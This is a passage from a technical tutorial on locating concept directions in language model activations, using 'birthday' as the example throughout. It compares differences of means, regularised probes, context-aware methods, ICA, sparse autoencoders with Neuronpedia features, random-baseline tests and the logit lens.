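| Difference of means (1, 0.5) | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.28 | 0.73 |
| Partial correction (8, 1) | 0.94 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 0.75 |
| Full correction (2, −1) | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

The groups are closer together along the corrected direction, but the spread within each group shrinks even more, so this direction separates them better. It looks less suitable for changing the model's behaviour. Adding (2, −1) to an activation lowers the second coordinate, which is higher in real birthday texts, so the result doesn't resemble an ordinary birthday text. Multiplying (2, −1) by the covariance matrix gives (1.2, 0.6), which points the same way as the original difference of means.

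The partial correction in the table adds a constant, λ = 1, to each variance before inverting the covariance matrix Σ. Real models need something like this because with 4,096 coordinates, Σ has more than 8 million distinct entries to estimate, and it has no inverse if there are fewer texts than coordinates. As λ increases from zero, the direction moves from the fully corrected one toward the difference of means.

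Sadeghi and Becker used this to compare a range of directions between the two ends, for truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Detection worked best when λ was close to the average variance of a coordinate, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on held-out texts, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain difference of means. For steering, they compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount, and the best directions were closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, the direction that detected best affected the answers only 21 to 64% as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment, that direction steered about as well as the difference of means, and one in between did 27 to 56% better, but most of that advantage shrank or disappeared when the same kind of text was used for both detection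 and steering.

Logistic regression and the difference of means sometimes give nearly the same direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an average cosine between the two directions of 0.99 for compassion in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, the cosines were 0.94 and 0.80. The directions differed most for honesty in the Qwen model, where the honest and dishonest texts overlapped most.

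A regularised probe is therefore the better choice for detecting birthdays in texts like the ones it was trained on. The difference of means is a better starting point for steering, or when there are only a few dozen texts. It also suits new texts that differ from the training texts, because the probe's covariance correction depends on the mix of topics in the training set. If cheerfulness and the second coordinate are no longer correlated in the new texts, subtracting that coordinate adds noise instead of removing it. Both directions are quick to compute, and a low cosine between them is a reason to look at what varies within each group.

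### A thousand concepts from generated stories

Scherbakov and colleagues carried out the largest test of the difference of means so far. It covered 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts relevant to AI safety, such as honesty and deception, in the base and chat versions of Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They described each contrast in one or two sentences. Two other language models then wrote 1,000 stories for each side, in five languages and ten genres, from diaries to news reports. Each story had a counterpart on the other side with the same setting and characters, so that ideally only the concept differed. The 2 million stories cost about $500, or $0.48 per pair of concepts.

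A researcher needs many more texts to compare a birthday direction with other directions, or to read off its largest coordinates, than to sort stories. With only 8 stories per side, the directions classified held-out stories with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93, depending on the model, but two directions computed from separate sets of 8 had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. Good classification is therefore weak evidence that the direction itself is accurate. With 128 stories per side, AUROC rose to 0.985–0.997 and the cosine to 0.91–0.93. When Scherbakov and colleagues split the full 1,000 stories per side into halves of 500, the two resulting directions had a cosine of 0.994 to 0.995.

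These figures fit a simple model in which each estimate is the true direction plus random noise that averages out over *n* stories. The expected cosine between two estimates is then *n* / (*n* + *k*), where *k* measures how noisy a single story is. The results for 8 and 128 stories both give a *k* of roughly 9 to 13, while the halves of 500 give only about 3. This is probably because the smaller samples drew stories with and without the concept independently, whereas the halves kept each story with its matched partner, so their shared setting cancelled. By this estimate, matching reduces noise about as much as using four times as many stories. Thirty matched pairs should give a cosine of around 0.9 for a typical concept in this collection.

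Birthday may need more or fewer texts than the typical concept, depending on the contrast. Directions took more stories to settle when the two sides used similar words, so birthdays against anniversaries will probably need more texts than birthdays against invoices. A trial with 8 stories per side gives a hint of how many are needed, because concepts that were classified well with 8 stories also tended to have directions that settled quickly.

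The directions also worked on kinds of stories that were not used to compute them. Median AUROC was at least 0.997 for a language left out of the calculation, 0.999 for a genre left out, and 0.993 for stories by the other generating model. However, a classifier that counted words and word pairs in the English stories reached a median of 0.986 without using a language model's activations. Words such as "cake" and "candles" would make birthday stories just as easy to identify.

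Scherbakov and colleagues tested whether the directions depended on such words. For ten concepts, they replaced the 30 most distinctive words in the texts with the concept, and the 30 most distinctive in those without it, with fillers such as "thing" and "place". The cosine between the old and new directions was 0.94 to 0.98 for eight of the concepts, 0.91 for universalism, and 0.78 for a concept about pushing utilitarian reasoning. Most of these directions evidently depend on more than the replaced words, although they may still depend on the many less distinctive words that remained in the stories.

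Natural text is a harder test. Scherbakov and colleagues searched 128,000 chat exchanges and 128,000 passages of web text for the strongest matches to each concept, and had another language model check whether the marked words expressed it. Every pair had at least one confirmed example in every model family, and more than 98% of pairs had at least 16 in one of the two collections. But only about half of the top-ranked texts contained a confirmed match. A birthday direction with similar accuracy would be useful for collecting candidate passages for a person to read, but not for counting how many texts in a collection mention birthdays.

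To test steering, they added each direction to the chat models' activations while the models answered 24 neutral prompts per pair of concepts. A judge gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, staying on topic and being fluent. They combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any rating is zero. At the best layer and strength, the average score was 1.24 for Qwen, 1.27 for Llama and 1.18 for Gemma. An unsteered answer can also happen to express the concept, so these scores don't measure the gain from steering alone. At the highest steering strength, 47% of Qwen's answers became repetitive when steered toward the second concept of a pair, compared with 2% of Gemma's.

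Related concepts had very similar directions. In Qwen3-8B, the direction for warmth versus coldness had a cosine of 0.943 with empathy versus indifference and 0.850 with care versus harm, while its median cosine with all the other concepts was 0.163. A cosine of 0.943 is an angle of about 19 degrees. Two estimates of the same direction from 500 stories each differ by only about 6 degrees, so with that many stories the warmth and empathy directions are measurably different. With 8 stories per side, the difference would be too small to distinguish from noise. Even though the two directions differ, a text with a high projection on one will usually have a high projection on the other.

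Overlap on this scale can affect what a model does. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) used differences of means to compute one direction for whether an argument is logically valid and another for whether a statement is true. In two Qwen models, the average cosine similarity between these directions was 0.53 to 0.64, compared with values between −0.17 and 0.13 for two control concepts. Adding the truth direction changed the models' judgments of validity, and adding the validity direction changed their judgments of truth. A researcher who finds a birthday direction should therefore compute directions for weddings, anniversaries and parties in the same way, and check how closely they align with the birthday direction.

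### When the context changes along with the concept

Matched stories are easy to generate, but collected texts are rarely so well balanced. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* tests the effect of imbalance using grammatical number, where the correct answer is always clear. The task is to use the activations to classify a subject as singular ("The boy") or plural ("The boys"). Some subjects are simple, and others include a relative clause, as in "The grandfather that the father visits". In the training data, 95% of the singular subjects were simple and 95% of the plural ones had a relative clause. The researchers then tested the directions on data with the same imbalance, with no imbalance, and with the imbalance reversed.

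The table gives the accuracy at layer 10 of GPT-2, in percent. The first row shows the accuracy that answering "plural" for every relative clause would give, and is not a result from the experiment.

| Method | Same imbalance | Balanced | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative clause means plural | 95 | 50 | 5 |
| Difference of means | 93.3 | 50.0 | 6.0 |
| Logistic regression | 93.2 | 56.6 | 19.2 |
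| CARE, shared direction only | 99.4 | 90.9 | 84.5 |
| CARE, shared and context-specific | 99.7 | 92.0 | 85.9 |

The difference of means behaved almost exactly like the rule about relative clauses, but its 93.3% score on familiar data did not reveal this. Logistic regression did only slightly better, so choosing a different formula would not have solved the problem.

CARE also needs a label for each text's context. It fits one direction shared by all contexts and, for each context, a second direction at right angles to the shared one. It trains these directions so that the sum of a text's projections onto the shared direction and its own context's direction predicts the concept. The GPT-2 version adds a penalty if the shared direction does much worse in one context than on average. For birthday, the contexts might be greeting cards, diaries, news reports and fiction. The shared direction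 would represent what birthdays have in common across them, and only this direction can be used for a text from a new context.

The context-specific direction was less reliable than the shared direction. On the reversed data, the shared direction alone scored 68.5% in Gemma 2B and 79.4% in Ministral 3B, a small model from the French company Mistral. Adding the context-specific direction lowered these scores to 12.8% and 6.1%, which suggests that it had mostly captured the imbalance again. The shared direction is therefore the safer detector when nobody knows whether new texts have the same imbalance.

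Steering gave different results from detection. The researchers replaced each activation's component along a direction with the component from a sentence of the opposite number, then checked whether GPT-2 preferred the wrong verb, such as "are" after "The boy". On the reversed data, steering with the difference of means made the wrong verb about three times as likely as the right one. With both versions of CARE, the right verb remained more likely. The earlier arithmetic may explain this. A contaminated difference of means still contains the whole concept, plus 0.9 of something else, so it can change the model's behaviour even when it is useless as a detector.

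A simpler remedy, which the comparison left out, is to compute a difference of means within each context and average the results. The context cancels because both groups in each difference share it. Only about 30 of the 600 training sentences (5%) went against the pattern, so these averages would be noisy. Someone still collecting birthday texts can avoid the problem by gathering equal numbers of birthday and non-birthday texts in every context.

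### Fitting several concepts at once

Texts about birthdays also tend to involve parties, presents, cake and family. Instead of finding a matched comparison for each of these, a researcher can label every text for all of them and estimate all the directions together. The model to fit says that each activation is a constant plus the sum of the directions for the concepts present. With the labels in a matrix *Y* and the activations in a matrix *Z*, both with their column averages subtracted, the solution is:

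B = (YᵀY / n + αI)⁻¹ (YᵀZ / n)

Each row of *B* is the direction for one concept with the other labelled concepts held constant. The number of texts is *n*, and α is a small constant that keeps the result stable when concepts are rare or strongly correlated. This is ridge regression, a standard statistical method. In the invented greeting-card example, it would put the 0.9 of greeting in the greeting row and almost none of it in the birthday row.

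*ConceptBasis* (Zhou and Gerych, 2026) applied this formula to 256 visual concepts. It used photographs and captions embedded by the image–text model SigLIP 2, so its results are not evidence about the activations of a text-only language model. It also passed the embeddings through small added networks trained to match photographs with their captions. On the outputs of these networks, replacing differences of means with joint regression reduced the typical overlap between concept directions from 0.171 to 0.111. Also training the networks to push the concept directions apart reduced the overlap to 0.057, but reshaping the embeddings in this way would not show how an existing model represents birthdays. The full method was also somewhat worse at detecting the named concept, with an AUROC of 0.868 compared with 0.907 for differences of means, because a correlated concept is often a useful clue.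 A birthday direction that includes some cake and candles will likewise find more birthdays than one from which the regression has removed them.

Joint regression can only correct for concepts that someone has labelled, and it needs texts that contain one concept without the other. If every birthday text in the collection is also a party text, no calculation can separate the two. In the greeting example, where the labels have a correlation of 0.9, regression can separate the concepts, but the random error in each direction has about five times the variance it would have with uncorrelated labels. A researcher would need roughly five times as many texts to reach the same precision, so it is usually easier to write some birthday texts without a party and some party texts without a birthday.

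## Finding directions without labels

With word lists or labelled texts, the researcher has to choose the concept first. An algorithm can instead find directions from the activations alone, and the researcher can then look for one that stands for birthday. The algorithm needs a rule for which directions to prefer, and only some rules give a concept as rare as birthday its own direction.

### Three rules for choosing directions

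Principal component analysis (PCA), which Kozlowski and colleagues applied to their 28 scales, prefers the directions along which the data vary most. If *m* is the average activation, the first direction is the unit vector *v* that maximises:

average of (v · (h − m))²

Each later direction maximises the same quantity among all directions at right angles to the earlier ones, until there are as many directions as coordinates.

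PCA ranks directions by variance, which favours common concepts. Suppose birthday is present at strength 1 on 0.05% of tokens, and "this text is in English" at strength 1 on half of them. An on–off quantity present in a share *p* of cases has variance p(1 − p), so birthday contributes 0.0005 and English contributes 0.25, or 500 times as much. PCA would probably rank English near the top and spread birthday over many minor components.

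Independent component analysis (ICA) was developed to separate mixed signals, such as a recording of several people talking at once, as Musil and Mareček (2022) explain in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*. It aims to make the projections statistically independent, so that the value on one axis gives no information about the value on another, whereas PCA only makes them uncorrelated. Most versions first rescale the data so that every direction has a variance of 1, then look for directions whose projections are least like a bell curve. A common measure is excess kurtosis, which is calculated by averaging the fourth power of the rescaled projection and subtracting 3, and is 0 for a bell curve. In the invented example, it is about 2,000 for birthday and −2 for English. Birthday's rarity makes it hard to find with PCA but easier to find with ICA, although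 interference from other concepts would make its excess kurtosis much smaller than in the example.

Researchers have mostly applied ICA to older word vectors. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) applied it to vectors with 300 coordinates and found one axis with high values for "dishes", "meat" and "noodles", and another for "cars" and "ferrari". "Ferrari" also had a high value on an Italian axis, so two axes captured most of its meaning. Musil and Mareček found that most ICA components corresponded to a recognisable feature of meaning, and that adding two components could find words with both features.

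The components that ICA finds are not fully independent, and *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024) studies the remaining dependence. They can also differ between runs, so *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA* (2024) clusters the components from several runs and interprets the one at the centre of each cluster. A more basic limit is that standard ICA, like PCA, returns at most one component per coordinate, so if a model represents more concepts than it has coordinates, some can't have their own component.

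A sparse autoencoder avoids this limit by learning a dictionary with many more directions than coordinates. It is a small network with two parts, an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder turns the activation *h* into a list *z* of feature strengths. Each row of W_enc works like a linear probe for one feature, and ReLU replaces negative readings with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as ĥ, by adding up the columns of W_dec in proportion to the strengths. Each column is a direction of length 1. Training adjusts both parts to minimise:

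loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two.

In the earlier triangle of birthday, invoice and volcano, the three directions can serve as both the encoder's rows and the decoder's columns, with no constants and λ = 0.1. For birthday alone, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, the decoder rebuilds (1, 0) exactly, and the loss is 0.1. For birthday and invoice together, the strengths are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the rebuilt activation is (0.25, 0.43), half its proper size. The loss rises to 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35. Even with birthday alone, a strength of 0.95 would give a slightly lower loss than the correct strength of 1, because it would reduce the penalty by more than it would increase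 the error. Newer designs avoid this problem. TopK autoencoders keep only a fixed number of the strongest features, and JumpReLU autoencoders set a feature to zero unless it passes a learned threshold.

Training a sparse autoencoder takes fairly little compute. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on the activations of Gemma 2 2B, which have 2,304 coordinates. Each autoencoder took about 12 hours to train on one GPU, using 500 million tokens of text.

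### How features get their labels

Training produces features without names, and there are too many for people to read through, so researchers ask a second language model to label them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes one procedure. It records each feature's strength on 64-token fragments from 50,000 lines of web text, rescales the strengths to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and selects the 20 fragments with the highest values. GPT-4 reads five of these fragments, along with the rescaled strengths, and tries to describe when the feature is active. GPT-3.5 then uses the description to predict the feature's strengths on ten fragments, typically a mixture of strong examples and random text. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

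A feature can score well even if it covers only part of what its label describes. For example, a feature that is active only on "birthday cake" could be labeled "birthdays" and still score well, because the test would rarely include a birthday that the feature misses. If about one token in 2,000 involves a birthday, five random fragments (320 tokens) will usually contain none. A low score can mislead too. According to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), some features with low scores are better described by their effect on the model's output than by the texts on which they are active.

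Neuronpedia is a public website where anyone can look up dictionary features. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* explains that each feature has a page with statistics, example texts, automatic labels and a box for testing new text. Neuronpedia's labelling methods differ in what they show the model that writes the labels. An older one, *oai_token-act-pair*, adapts a method from OpenAI and shows tokens with the feature's strength on each. A variant from May 2025, *np_token-act-pair-logits*, also shows the output tokens that the feature promotes most. A third method, *np_acts-logits-general*, shows 24 tokens around the feature's strongest activation and the ten output tokens it promotes most. Labels from this third method need checking, since one recent label is just the letter "M" and another is hundreds of words of the labelling model's deliberation about what the label should be.

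### Birthday features in public models

A feature's page on Neuronpedia also lists the tokens whose scores the feature raises or lowers most. Neuronpedia computes this list by taking the dot product of the feature's decoder direction with each token's row of the unembedding. The result is how much one unit of the feature directly changes the token's score, ignoring any effect through later layers.

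The table shows the five highest-scoring words for several birthday features, after merging forms that differ only in capitals, spaces or endings and leaving out word fragments.

| Model and layer | Favoured words | Share of tokens on which the feature is active |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 0 | birthday 3.87, anniversary 1.92, birth 1.46, wedding 1.44, Christmas 1.25 | 0.011% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 10 | celebration 1.23, birthday 1.08, cake 1.05, gift 1.04, wishes 1.00 | 0.019% |
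| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | birthday 1.70, cumpleaños 1.34, 🎂 1.28, anniversaire 1.13, Geburtstag 1.13 | 0.047% |
| Gemma 2 9B (chat version), layer 31 | birthday 2.13, Geburtstag 1.55, cumpleaños 1.38, 🎂 1.34, 生日 1.32 | 0.049% |
| Gemma 3 27B (chat version), layer 53 | 🎂 1.03, cake 0.95, 蛋糕 0.92, birthday 0.89, bash 0.75 | 0.006% |

The Gemma 2 9B feature is the clearest example. Its labels on Neuronpedia, generated by three models, are "references to birthdays and birthday celebrations", "birthdays", and "birthday, birthday party". It favours the word for birthday in English, German, Spanish and Chinese. Two other features on Neuronpedia favour similar words, with French in place of Chinese. One is the feature from the smaller Gemma 2 2B. The other is from layer 12 of the base version of Gemma 2 9B, and is active about twice as often as the one at layer 31. These directions evidently represent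 more than the spelling of "birthday".

In GPT-2 small, the words that a "birthday" feature favours change with depth. Neuronpedia's layer-0 feature comes from a dictionary trained on the stream before the first layer. GPT-2 uses the same table to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, so the words this feature favours are close to a list of the token's nearest neighbours. By layer 10, the leading words are ones that might follow "birthday", such as "celebration", "cake" and "gift", which makes sense because only two of the model's twelve layers remain before it predicts the next token. The two features come from separately trained dictionaries, though, so the lists don't prove that the layer-0 direction turns into the layer-10 one.

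The Gemma 3 27B feature on Neuronpedia, also from a late layer, favours the cake emoji most, followed by "cake" in English and Chinese, then "birthday". But not all late-layer features favour the next word. The Gemma 2 9B feature, from about three quarters of the way through its model, favours "birthday" itself.

The scores are not comparable across models. The Gemma 2 feature's score of 2.13 doesn't make it more than twice as related to birthdays as the Gemma 3 feature, whose highest score is 1.03. The size of a score depends on the lengths of the unembedding's rows, and moving one unit along a direction may affect a model with short activations much more than one with long activations. The shares of active tokens aren't directly comparable either, because Neuronpedia measured Gemma 2's on a general text collection and Gemma 3's on chat conversations. The Gemma 3 dictionary is also about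 16 times larger, so other features in it may cover some of the birthdays.

### Birthdays and birthdates in GPT-2

GPT-2 small has separate features for the celebration and the date of birth at layer 8. Neuronpedia's birthday feature makes the model more likely to predict "celebrations" (1.13), "birthday" (0.94), "anniversary" (0.93) and "wishes" (0.84). Neuronpedia labels the other feature "information about the birthdates of individuals". It makes "daughter" (0.92), "eldest" (0.88), "surname" (0.80) and "unmarried" (0.75) more likely, and neither "birthday" nor "born" is in its top ten. The family words suggest biographies, where a date of birth often comes just before a phrase like "the eldest daughter of".

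The birthdate feature is active on 0.109% of tokens, about 14 times as many as the birthday feature, which is active on 0.008%. A researcher who searched GPT-2 for a single "birthday" direction could miss the more common sense. The birthdate feature comes from a dictionary with 24,576 entries and the birthday feature from one with 49,152, so they don't prove that either dictionary separates the two senses. But both dictionaries describe the same activations, and anyone can download them and compute the cosine between the two directions.

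The tokens that the features lower most give a hint that the birthday and birthdate directions are different, though most of these tokens are meaningless fragments such as "ondo" and "aunders". The birthday features at layers 8 and 10 share four of their ten most-lowered tokens. The birthdate feature shares four of its ten with another layer-8 feature on Neuronpedia, which favours years such as 1946 and 1961. The layer-8 birthday and birthdate features share none. Two unrelated lists of ten from a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would rarely overlap at all, although some fragments may appear in many features' lists.

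### A birthday label without birthday words

A feature from layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B is harder to interpret. Its label on Neuronpedia is "references to birthday celebrations and related events", but its top tokens are " Wheels" and " Dirt", both at 0.06. Of the top ten, only " annually" and a garbled entry that decodes to 歳, the Japanese character for years of age, have some connection to birthdays. The lowest score is −0.07, about the same size as the highest. A random direction would give a similar result, but in the Gemma 2 9B feature the highest score is 3.7 times the size of the lowest.

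The label can still be right despite this list, because it comes from the older method, which shows the labelling model the texts on which the feature is active but not the words it favours. The feature could detect birthdays well without directly raising the score of any birthday word. Layer 15 is about halfway through the model, and the remaining layers can turn the information into a prediction along other directions, as in the experiments by Lombardo and colleagues. Neuronpedia even has a Gemma 2 2B feature labelled "birthday" that lowers the score of " birthday" by 2.58 and raises the comma's by 0.52. It belongs to a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but predicts what a feed-forward layer will add to the stream. Such a feature could still be a good birthday detector, because after "birthday" a second "birthday" is unlikely and a comma is common.

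Small scores are also normal at this depth. A feature labelled "dashboard" on Neuronpedia, from layer 15 of the chat version of the same model, has a top score of only 0.10, but eight of its ten favoured tokens are forms or fragments of "dashboard". At layer 25 of the related Llama 3 8B, Neuronpedia's birthday feature reaches 0.64 for "birthday" and 0.54 for "party". It differs from the layer-15 birthday feature mainly in which words top the list. The dashboard feature shows that mid-layer features can have sensible lists, so the layer-15 birthday feature's list of " Wheels" and " Dirt" is mild evidence that it doesn't act directly on birthday words.

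It also doesn't confirm the label, which another model wrote based only on a few examples where the feature was strongly active. A more informative test would be to enter new sentences in Neuronpedia's test box, such as "She turned forty on Sunday" and "They married on Sunday", and see whether the feature is active on the first but not the second.

### Larger dictionaries split and combine features

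A good birthday feature doesn't show that the model itself treats "birthday" as a unit, since the autoencoder may have divided the activations that way only because doing so lowers its loss. One reason for doubt is that the features depend on the size of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) describe an early example from Anthropic, in which a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split in a larger dictionary into one feature for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that features often keep splitting as the dictionary grows, and that many of the new features are only more selective versions of existing ones. A birthday feature might split in the same way into features for children's parties, greetings and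 milestone ages.

Larger dictionaries also combine concepts, because doing so can reduce the penalty on total strength. Suppose "birthday" and "party" have directions at right angles and are both present at strength 1. If the penalty is λ times the total strength, representing them with two features gives a penalty of 2λ. A single "birthday party" feature, pointing halfway between the two, rebuilds the same activation with a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The loss falls by about 0.59λ even though the new feature adds no information. A dictionary with enough room will tend to add such combinations if they occur often.

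Leask and colleagues tested for both effects with eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features. They inserted features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and measured the error in the rebuilt activations. Features whose cosine similarity with every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, because the smaller dictionary lacked their information. Features more similar to existing ones tended to increase it, because the combined dictionary counted the same information twice. They also trained one sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of another. The new autoencoder split a feature for "Einstein" into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They recommend choosing a dictionary size that suits the task, because they expect no single size to give the right units for every task.

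*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes a related problem, in which a specific feature can keep a general one from activating. For example, a feature for words beginning with "L" may be inactive on "lion" because a dedicated "lion" feature is active instead. A birthday feature with this problem would miss phrases that are common enough to have their own features. The researcher should therefore look at all the features that are active on a birthday text, including those without "birthday" in their label.

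### Different seeds give different dictionaries

Even autoencoders of the same size can learn different features from the same data. Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same feature in the other dictionary, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. Two dictionaries of 32,768 features for a layer of Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, and two of 131,000 features for a layer of Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When they trained nine dictionaries for Pythia, each with a different seed, about 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight.

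Many of the features without a counterpart were easy to interpret, so a sensible label does not mean that a feature will reappear. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses. However, autoencoders with the penalty on total strength agreed with each other more than TopK ones did, and earlier studies of GPT-2 that used this penalty and smaller dictionaries found more than 90% agreement.

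Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report a higher figure from a larger test. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features for layer 7 of GPT-2, and counted two features as a match if their decoder directions had a cosine of at least 0.7. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other dictionaries. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. Matched features are only loosely "the same feature", because their directions can be up to about 46 degrees apart, compared with about 6 degrees between Scherbakov and colleagues' repeated estimates.

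Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing a set of stable features from the rebuilt activations harmed both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features were more often about spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic labels, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

As a group, the unstable features occupied a similar region of the space in every run, so they were not simply noise, but each run divided that region differently. A researcher who finds an unstable birthday feature may therefore have found a reproducible region, but a somewhat arbitrary direction within it.

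These experiments have no reported results for "birthday". The concept resembles the stable features in its meaning and its many phrasings, but it is rare, and unstable features tended to be rarer. Checking several independently trained dictionaries of the same layer would show whether a birthday feature is stable for a particular model.

### Comparison with random baselines

Features can also get good labels and benchmark scores when the model has learned nothing from text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on untrained models with random weights. By automatic scores, the features were about as interpretable as those from trained models. A later version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, limits the finding to "many settings".

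Korznikov and colleagues used a trained language model but restricted what the autoencoder could learn. In one baseline, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values, and in another, they fixed the encoder at random values. In a third, they let the decoder's directions change during training but kept each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The table gives results for Gemma 2 2B at layer 12, with about 160 features active per token.

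| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Detecting a concept with one feature | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The detection test picks the feature that best separates texts with a concept, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it. Guessing scores 0.5 on this test. The editing test changes one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, and checks that other facts about it stay the same. For automatic labels, the fully trained dictionary scored 0.90, and the dictionary whose decoder stayed close to its random starting values scored 0.88.

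The paper's main comparison uses the best baseline for each test. The best baseline on detection scored 0.69, against 0.72 for the trained dictionary, and a different baseline scored 0.73 on editing, against the trained dictionary's 0.72. No single baseline matched the trained dictionary on every test. The dictionary with the fixed random decoder, for example, came close on detection but was far behind on editing.

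Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. The features' frequencies ranged from about 0.0003% to 6%, and a feature as rare as Gemma 2's birthday feature would fall near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. Four kinds of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. If autoencoders recovered features strictly in order of frequency, even TopK would miss most features rarer than about 0.09%, including one as rare as the birthday feature.

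Real dictionaries evidently do better than this with birthday. One reason may be that the artificial data had more active features per coordinate. The earlier estimate for random directions gives interference of about 0.44 on each reading for 20 active features in 100 coordinates, compared with 0.26 for 160 in Gemma's 2,304 coordinates.

### The case for the features

Soon after the random-model result appeared, several commenters in a forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, argued that it exposes a weakness in the scoring rather than in the features. An autoencoder trained on a random model still finds features that respond to a single token, because each token still has its own vector. A label such as "active on the word 'file'" is the easiest kind to verify, so these features raise the average score. One commenter quotes a 2023 test in which Anthropic found many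 single-token features in a random one-layer model but could make little sense of the rest.

This reply is incomplete, because Korznikov and colleagues' restricted dictionaries also produced broader features, including one for words that express kindness. Their own statistics are a better defence of trained dictionaries. They compared trained dictionaries with baselines 30 times, across three model layers and two designs, with three seeds each. The trained dictionary was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for variance explained, in 21 for detection and in 20 for editing. Some of the baselines were deliberately weak, but the trained dictionaries still have a real advantage that the headline averages understate.

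The baseline with the best editing score is also not fully random. Each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but it can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, the editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681. The tighter limit still allows a cosine of 0.31 with a learned direction, about 15 times the typical cosine between random directions in 2,304 coordinates. In the other two baselines, either the encoder or the decoder was free to learn. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current tests and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

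*Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) acknowledges that the features autoencoders find vary between runs, but describes autoencoders as particularly effective for tracking how a model changes during further training. Simple methods outperformed autoencoders at steering in the AxBench benchmark.

The lists of favoured words provide evidence about the birthday direction that the benchmark averages don't. An autoencoder is trained only on activations, without the unembedding. If the Gemma 2 9B feature had an arbitrary direction, multiplying it by the unembedding should give an arbitrary list of tokens. Instead, the top ten tokens, out of a vocabulary of about 256,000, are all forms of "birthday", translations of it or a cake emoji. Chance can't plausibly explain that, so the direction must reflect something the model learned about birthdays. It could still be one of several ways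 to divide up that knowledge, and an autoencoder with another seed or a larger dictionary might divide it differently.

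## Finding a direction through the model's output words

Researchers could recognise some dictionary features as "birthday" from the lists of words those features made more likely. They can also start from the token " birthday" and find the direction that makes the model write it. This needs no labelled texts or dictionary, and at the last layer it needs no computation either, because the unembedding already contains the direction.

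### From the last layer to the logit lens

A token's score is the dot product of its unembedding row with the final activation, so a step along the " birthday" row raises that token's score more than an equal step in any other direction. But the probabilities depend only on differences between scores. If " birthday" scores 2 points more than " anniversary", it is e² (about 7.4) times as likely. Subtracting the " anniversary" row from the " birthday" row therefore gives the direction that most increases the odds of " birthday" over " anniversary".

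The logit lens applies the unembedding's rows to activations from earlier layers. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described it in 2020. For an activation *h* from any layer, it is:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here W_U is the unembedding and "norm" is the model's final rescaling step. The result is the prediction the model would make if all the remaining layers added nothing. *J-Space* (2026), a tutorial, applies this method to Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers examined, the top tokens are tentative continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

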